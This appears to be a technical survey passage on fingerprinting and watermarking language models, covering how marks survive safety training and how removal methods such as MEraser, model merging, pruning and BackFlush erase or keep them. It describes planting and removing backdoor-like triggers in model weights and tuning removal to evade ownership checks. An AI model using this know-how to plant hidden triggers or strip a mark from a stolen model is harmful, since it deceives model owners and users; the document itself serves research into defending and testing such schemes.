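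For the fingerprint, the number of separately marked copies matters more than the number of queries. All 128 queries in a copy go through the same training run, so they may survive or fail together. The tester calculates the difference between the safety and harmless versions of each copy and averages the five differences. If those differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin is

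2.78 × 10 / √5 = 12 percentage points

With only three copies, the margin would be 25 points. The multiplier would be 4.30 instead of 2.78 because fewer copies give a less certain estimate of the standard deviation.

Suppose the largest amount of training gives these average results for the marked copies:

| Measure | Before | After harmless preferences | After safety preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
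| Harmful requests refused | 50% | 51% | 80% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Benchmark accuracy | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| Fingerprint queries matched | 98% | 85% | 60% |

This training meets the definition of strong if each copy gives similar results. Further training of any kind lowers the fingerprint's match rate by 13 points, and safety training lowers it by another 25 (interval about 13 to 37). The owner would still get about 77 matches from 128 queries, which is enough for a positive verdict under many rules.

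To help set that rule, the tester sends all 640 secret queries to each unmarked model. If a run produces no matches, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false match rate is about 0.5%, assuming the queries are independent. The tester should also check each template separately, because an average across templates could hide one that unrelated models often match.

The tester can then use the failed replies to work out what happened to the fingerprint. After safety training, about 51 queries per copy fail. If 40 of those replies are refusals, the tester can repeat the queries with sampling switched on and use the weights to measure the probability of each secret answer. Secret answers that are still the second most likely reply, behind a refusal, remain in the model, and an owner might recover them with more queries. If the replies are ordinary answers and the secret answers have become as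 unlikely as they are in the unmarked model, training has erased the association between query and secret answer.

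## Testing against deliberate removal

A host that expects a fingerprint can try to erase it from the weights, even without knowing the secret queries. Safety researchers have already built tools for a very similar problem, which is removing a backdoor that an attacker may have planted in a downloaded model when the trigger is unknown. A fingerprint like the hedgehog pair is also a backdoor, so a tool that removes unknown backdoors can remove the fingerprint too. Liu and colleagues sort changes to a model into benign and adversarial ones, but running such a tool could be either, depending on whether the host wants to remove an attacker's backdoor or the fingerprint.

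### Erasing and repairing

*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a backdoor-removal method called SEAM to language models. It first trains the marked model on 300 mismatched examples, in which each question is paired with the answer to a different one. This disrupts the links between prompts and replies, including the link between the secret prompt and reply that form the fingerprint. It then trains the model on 600 correct examples to repair the damage. The fingerprint doesn't return because the secret pair isn't in the repair data.

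The researchers tested Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and UTF. UTF builds its queries and answers from tokens that the model rarely saw in training. They marked Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and AmberChat 7B with each scheme. All nine marked models gave the expected answer to every query before the treatment and to none after it.

The repair worked less evenly. For UTF and Chain & Hash, the repaired models had lower perplexity on ordinary text than the marked ones, probably because planting the fingerprint had damaged the models. For Instructional Fingerprinting, perplexity stayed well above its starting point:

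| Model | Marked | After erasing | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.8 | 17.3 | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| AmberChat 7B | 4.3 | 25.2 | 9.1 |

Zhang and colleagues require the host to keep more than 90% of the marked model's accuracy. Across five benchmarks, the average accuracy of Mistral with a UTF fingerprint fell from 50.5% before removal to 45.5% after repair, which barely meets this requirement. On one benchmark, accuracy fell from 48% to 40%.

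Fu and colleagues also ran MEraser on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It evaded 100% of the queries in five of the six combinations of model and scheme, and 90% in the sixth. But they had to use different training settings for each scheme, and a host that doesn't know which scheme the owner used has no obvious way to choose the settings.

### Merging and pruning

Merging combines the weights of two or more models that developers fine-tuned from the same base. It requires no training. In its simplest form, with a share α for the marked model,

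merged = base + α × (marked − base) + (1 − α) × (other − base)

Merging the marked model with another model shrinks the change that planted the fingerprint. Suppose the secret answer scores 6.9 above the next-best answer in the marked model and 5 below the best answer in the other, and that merging averages these gaps according to each model's share. At equal shares, the secret answer still scores highest, by about 1. When the marked model's share is 40%, the secret answer falls 0.2 behind, and a host that always picks the top token will never return it. Real networks aren't this linear, but the example shows how a small change in the ratio could disable a whole set of similar fingerprints at once.

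Fu and colleagues merged marked models with clean ones at ratios of 4:6, 5:5 and 6:4. On Mistral, every fingerprint from all three schemes survived at every ratio. On Qwen, evasion at the three ratios was 0%, 100% and 40% for Implicit Fingerprint, and 0%, 100% and 0% for Instructional Fingerprinting. The paper's text reports only the 100% for Implicit Fingerprint and gives zero for the other ratios. Dilution should make evasion rise steadily with the clean model's share, so the peak at 5:5 is odd. Repeating the merges would show whether the peak is real.

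Instructional Fingerprinting was much easier to remove this way in other tests. When Zhang and colleagues merged marked Llama 2 models with WizardMath, a version of Llama 2 trained for mathematics, none of the Instructional Fingerprinting or UTF queries matched. Chain & Hash still matched 60% of its queries at a merge ratio of 4:6 and 80% at 5:5. Chain & Hash was the hardest tested scheme to remove by merging in both papers, but their results for Instructional Fingerprinting differ. The papers used different models, and WizardMath's substantial additional training may interfere with the fingerprint more than merging with a clean model does.

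Zhang and colleagues also tried four kinds of pruning on Llama 2. The table gives the share of fingerprint queries that still matched.

| Pruning method | Pruning ratio | Instructional Fingerprinting | UTF | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By size (L1 norm) | 5% | 87.5% | 3% | 30% |
| By size (L2 norm) | 5% | 100% | 81% | 40% |
| Random | 20% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| By estimated effect on errors (Taylor) | 20% | 100% | 3% | 70% |

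Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash would meet the thresholds of one match in eight and two matches in ten in every row. Pruning also raised perplexity in most cases, so the host would usually make the model worse and still leave the owner with enough evidence.

### Planting a fingerprint that survives merging

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MergePrint*, train the fingerprint on a simulated merge. The owner doesn't know which models a host will use, so the base model stands in for them:

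simulated merge = base + 0.1 × (marked − base)

Training adjusts the marked model until this heavily diluted version gives the secret answer. Before training, the researchers use GCG to find a query that already makes the answer fairly likely, so the weights need to change less. They also penalise queries that make the base model give the answer, because these would cause false matches.

MergePrint planted the answer "transformer" in WizardMath as a fingerprint and merged the model with Llama 2 7B Chat by several methods. The fingerprint could still be verified when WizardMath made up 10% of the merge. Fingerprints from TRAP and Instructional Fingerprinting almost disappeared when its share was 50% or less, even when the merged model performed well. In a merge of three models, two of which carried different MergePrint fingerprints, each fingerprint produced its planted answer in at least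 93% of samples at every ratio tested.

These percentages come from repeatedly sampling the reply to one query, so 100% can mean that a single fingerprint survived. A further test with 20 fingerprints gives a better idea of how often they fail. The researchers planted all 20 in one model and merged it with Llama 2 Chat in equal shares. Seventeen appeared in at least 96% of samples, two never appeared, and one appeared in 17%. "Table" survived and "House" vanished, so an owner who planted only one fingerprint could have picked one that failed.

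The researchers also merged the marked model with up to six others in equal proportions. The fingerprint survived except when they used TIES-merging and included Swallow 7B, a Llama 2 model with extensive further training in Japanese. When models change the same weight in opposite directions, TIES-merging keeps only one direction. Swallow's further training may have changed the weights so much that the merge often kept its direction.

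MergePrint also survived removal of the smallest 50% of weights, but not of the smallest 60%. None of the seven other models in the merging tests gave the secret answer. All seven descend from Llama 2, so the result is weak evidence of how often models from other families would give it.

A fingerprint that survives dilution may be easier to suppress. In the linear example above, an answer that must stay ahead at a 10% share needs a lead of at least 45 in the full model, which makes its probability practically 1. The measured results suggest something similar. After an equal merge, the model still gave the secret answer in 87% of samples at a temperature of 3, far above normal settings. A host that checks the model's confidence would probably notice such an answer, but Yamabe and colleagues didn't test this kind of check.

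### Removal tests on SAME

Song and colleagues also used MEraser and BEEAR to try to remove SAME, their watermark based on secret embeddings. BEEAR looks for changes to a model's internal activations that would trigger unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Both methods used 500 examples for removal and 1,000 for repair.

BEEAR had little effect on ordinary or secret-form answers, possibly because its user needs some idea of which behaviour to remove, and SAME's secret-form answers are mostly normal replies. MEraser damaged both kinds of answer, but both recovered during repair, whereas memorised pairs stayed erased. Ordinary examples can restore a general ability to answer questions, which seems to help the secret-form answers recover too.

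Song and colleagues report these results as curves of answer quality and don't say how many of the 20 fixed ownership questions still worked after either method. Those questions are closer to memorised pairs, so they could have failed while the general secret path recovered.

The third test, adversarial training, adds small changes to the ordinary embeddings, chosen to increase the model's errors, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. Here the changes weren't small. At the main setting, each of an embedding's 4,096 numbers shifts by 0.5, which gives the change a total length of

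0.5 × √4,096 = 32

compared with an average of 1.38 for the ordinary embeddings themselves. Both kinds of answer got worse and then stayed at about the same level. Asked in secret form how iPhones differ from Android phones, the retrained model replied, "The sum of the two numbers is 10." Its ordinary answer began sensibly and then became repetitive. So this training can damage the watermark, but in this test it also damaged the product. Song and colleagues didn't try weaker changes, and they leave open whether a host that knows the method could break only the secret path.

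### Removing a backdoor but keeping the watermark

A responsible host might want to remove an attacker's backdoor but keep the owner's mark. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) claim to do both without knowing the attacker's trigger or its payload (the response the trigger produces).

BackFlush relies on unlearning, which trains a model to lose something it has learned. The host can't directly remove a backdoor it doesn't know about, so the method trains the model on extra science questions and then makes it unlearn those, while continuing to train it on ordinary questions. Rachapudi and colleagues report that the backdoor disappears along with the extra material.

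They tried two kinds of unlearning. Gradient ascent reverses normal training by increasing the model's error on the extra questions. The alternative, rotation, turns the model's internal representation h of each extra question towards the opposite of its starting direction, by minimising

1 − cos(h, −h at the start)

This loss can't exceed 2, whereas gradient ascent can increase the error without limit. The table shows how often the malicious triggers worked, followed by the model's perplexity on simple stories.

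| Model | Before | After gradient ascent | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.6%, 5.7 | 1.4%, 10.5 | 1.0%, 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3%, 5.8 | 2.1%, 11.4 | 0.8%, 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.5%, 5.5 | 2.3%, 9.2 | 0.7%, 6.1 |

The watermark survived rotation on all three models but did not survive gradient ascent on any of them. (The paper's text describes the Llama and Qwen models as versions with about one billion weights, so their size is uncertain.) The backdoor results are strong, but the paper reports the watermark result only as a yes or no for each model, without naming the watermarking scheme or giving the number of queries that matched.

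The two earlier defences, BEEAR and Locphylax, also kept the watermark in this comparison, so a method doesn't need to be able to recognise a watermark to keep it. However, they left the triggers working 13% to 33% of the time.

Neither of BackFlush's training stages uses the owner's key or checks whether a hidden response is harmful. If an owner planted a hedgehog pair and an attacker planted an insult in the same way, the method would have no basis for keeping one and removing the other. The watermark in the experiments probably survived because of how its designers embedded it. The paper assumes that the watermark resists fine-tuning and model editing, so its survival is less surprising.

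BackFlush's detector has a similar problem. It trains the suspect model and a clean model on a new trigger, and treats a lower initial error in the suspect as a sign of an existing backdoor. A trigger-based watermark might lower the error too. The published test compares models with known backdoors against a clean one, so it doesn't show whether the detector would flag a model that carries only an owner's mark. A direct test of the whole method would plant harmless and malicious pairs with identical training and count how many of each survive.

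More information makes selective removal possible. An auditor with the owner's key could verify the watermark after each round of training and stop if it weakened. An auditor who knows the attacker's trigger could remove only the behaviour it activates. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction in a model's activations, which overlaps with the direction for refusals. Deleting the backdoor direction made models less safe, so the NEEDLE method edits the weights while preserving refusals. The method works when the defender knows something about the trigger. A host could perhaps remove a fingerprint the same way after the owner reveals a query in a dispute, but would have to check that the model still refused harmful requests.

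### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers learned much of this earlier from image classifiers. In *How Robust Is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas and colleagues (2022) tested published watermarks for these models against existing and new removal methods, with the same assumptions about the adversary throughout. By combining attacks, they removed every watermark in their survey.

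A language-model fingerprint's survival of one attack is weak evidence that it will survive another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, Instructional Fingerprinting kept all its matches after ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 conversations but lost them all after model merging. Chain & Hash lost all its matches after fine-tuning but kept most of them after merging.

A host could apply both, and the separate results suggest that the combination would defeat both schemes, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Most other removal tests on language models also apply one method at a time, so the lesson about combined attacks remains largely untested for these models. For example, no one has tested SAME against merging followed by MEraser. Researchers also haven't agreed on a common adversary to test against.

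### Controls for a removal test

As with safety fine-tuning, the tester should put an unmarked copy of the model through the same removal procedure. This helps detect false matches and separate the damage done by removal from any loss caused by the fingerprint. Song and colleagues tested an unmarked model after ordinary fine-tuning, but not after BEEAR, MEraser or adversarial training.

Testers should also fine-tune a marked copy on the same amount of ordinary data, to check whether the special removal data matters. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this control on Llama 2 with 300 normal examples. Instructional Fingerprinting still matched every query and UTF matched 75%, so the mismatched removal data seems to have mattered for those schemes. Chain & Hash matched none, so ordinary fine-tuning was enough to make that scheme fail.

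#### A realistic budget

Zhang and colleagues allow the host up to 10% of the original training cost. For a model trained on two trillion tokens, that covers 200 billion tokens of further training. MEraser makes at most 50 passes over its mismatched examples and ten over its correct ones, which comes to 21,000 examples, counting repeats. At 500 tokens each, that is about 10.5 million tokens, or roughly 1/19,000 of the allowance, so the limit rules out almost nothing that a host might try.

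A better upper limit on what an attacker would spend to remove a fingerprint is the cost of training or licensing a replacement of similar quality. That cost may be close to zero for the small models in these tests, because they have free alternatives. A thief with a leaked frontier model might save hundreds of millions of dollars and could afford a long search for a removal method. Owners therefore can't infer from cheap attacks on small models how much effort a valuable model's fingerprint would withstand.

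#### Tuning on the secret queries

A tester who adjusts the removal settings while watching the secret queries has information that the host lacks. Zhang and colleagues did this when they chose how many mismatched examples to use. About 40% of Instructional Fingerprinting queries still matched with 100 examples, about 14% with 200, and none with 300. They chose 300 and reported 100% evasion. They also adjusted the length and strength of training for each scheme.

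Their threat model says that the host knows neither the queries nor the answers, so it couldn't have seen these numbers. If it had picked one of the three sizes at random, its average evasion rate would have been

(60% + 86% + 100%) / 3 = 82%

At 14%, an owner with eight queries would still get about one match on average, and the usual rule for this scheme requires only one. A host could instead use the most aggressive setting that leaves the model useful enough, since it can measure usefulness without the secret queries. That strategy is fair, but the tester has to decide in advance how to choose the setting and apply the same rule to every scheme.

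Choosing the best result can inflate the evasion rate even when the settings are equally good. Suppose a tester tries 12 settings, and each truly defeats 80% of fingerprint queries. With ten independent queries, the chance that a given setting happens to defeat all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The chance that at least one of the 12 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)¹² = 74%

assuming that the settings succeed or fail independently. The tester would then usually report 100% evasion for a method whose real rate is 80%. On 128 new queries, the same setting would leave about 26 matches.

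The remedy is to tune the removal on practice fingerprints, as the adversary described by Nasery and colleagues can. The tester chooses the settings using the practice fingerprints and the model's accuracy, then freezes them and runs the removal once on models with different secret keys. Reporting the evasion rates on both sets of fingerprints would show how much the tuning helped. None of the removal tests above includes both rates.

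The same rule applies to claims that a mark survives. Rachapudi and colleagues chose rotation after finding that gradient ascent destroyed the watermark. Because they chose the method partly for its effect on that watermark, a fair test of whether BackFlush preserves watermarks would need schemes and keys that they did not use in making the choice.
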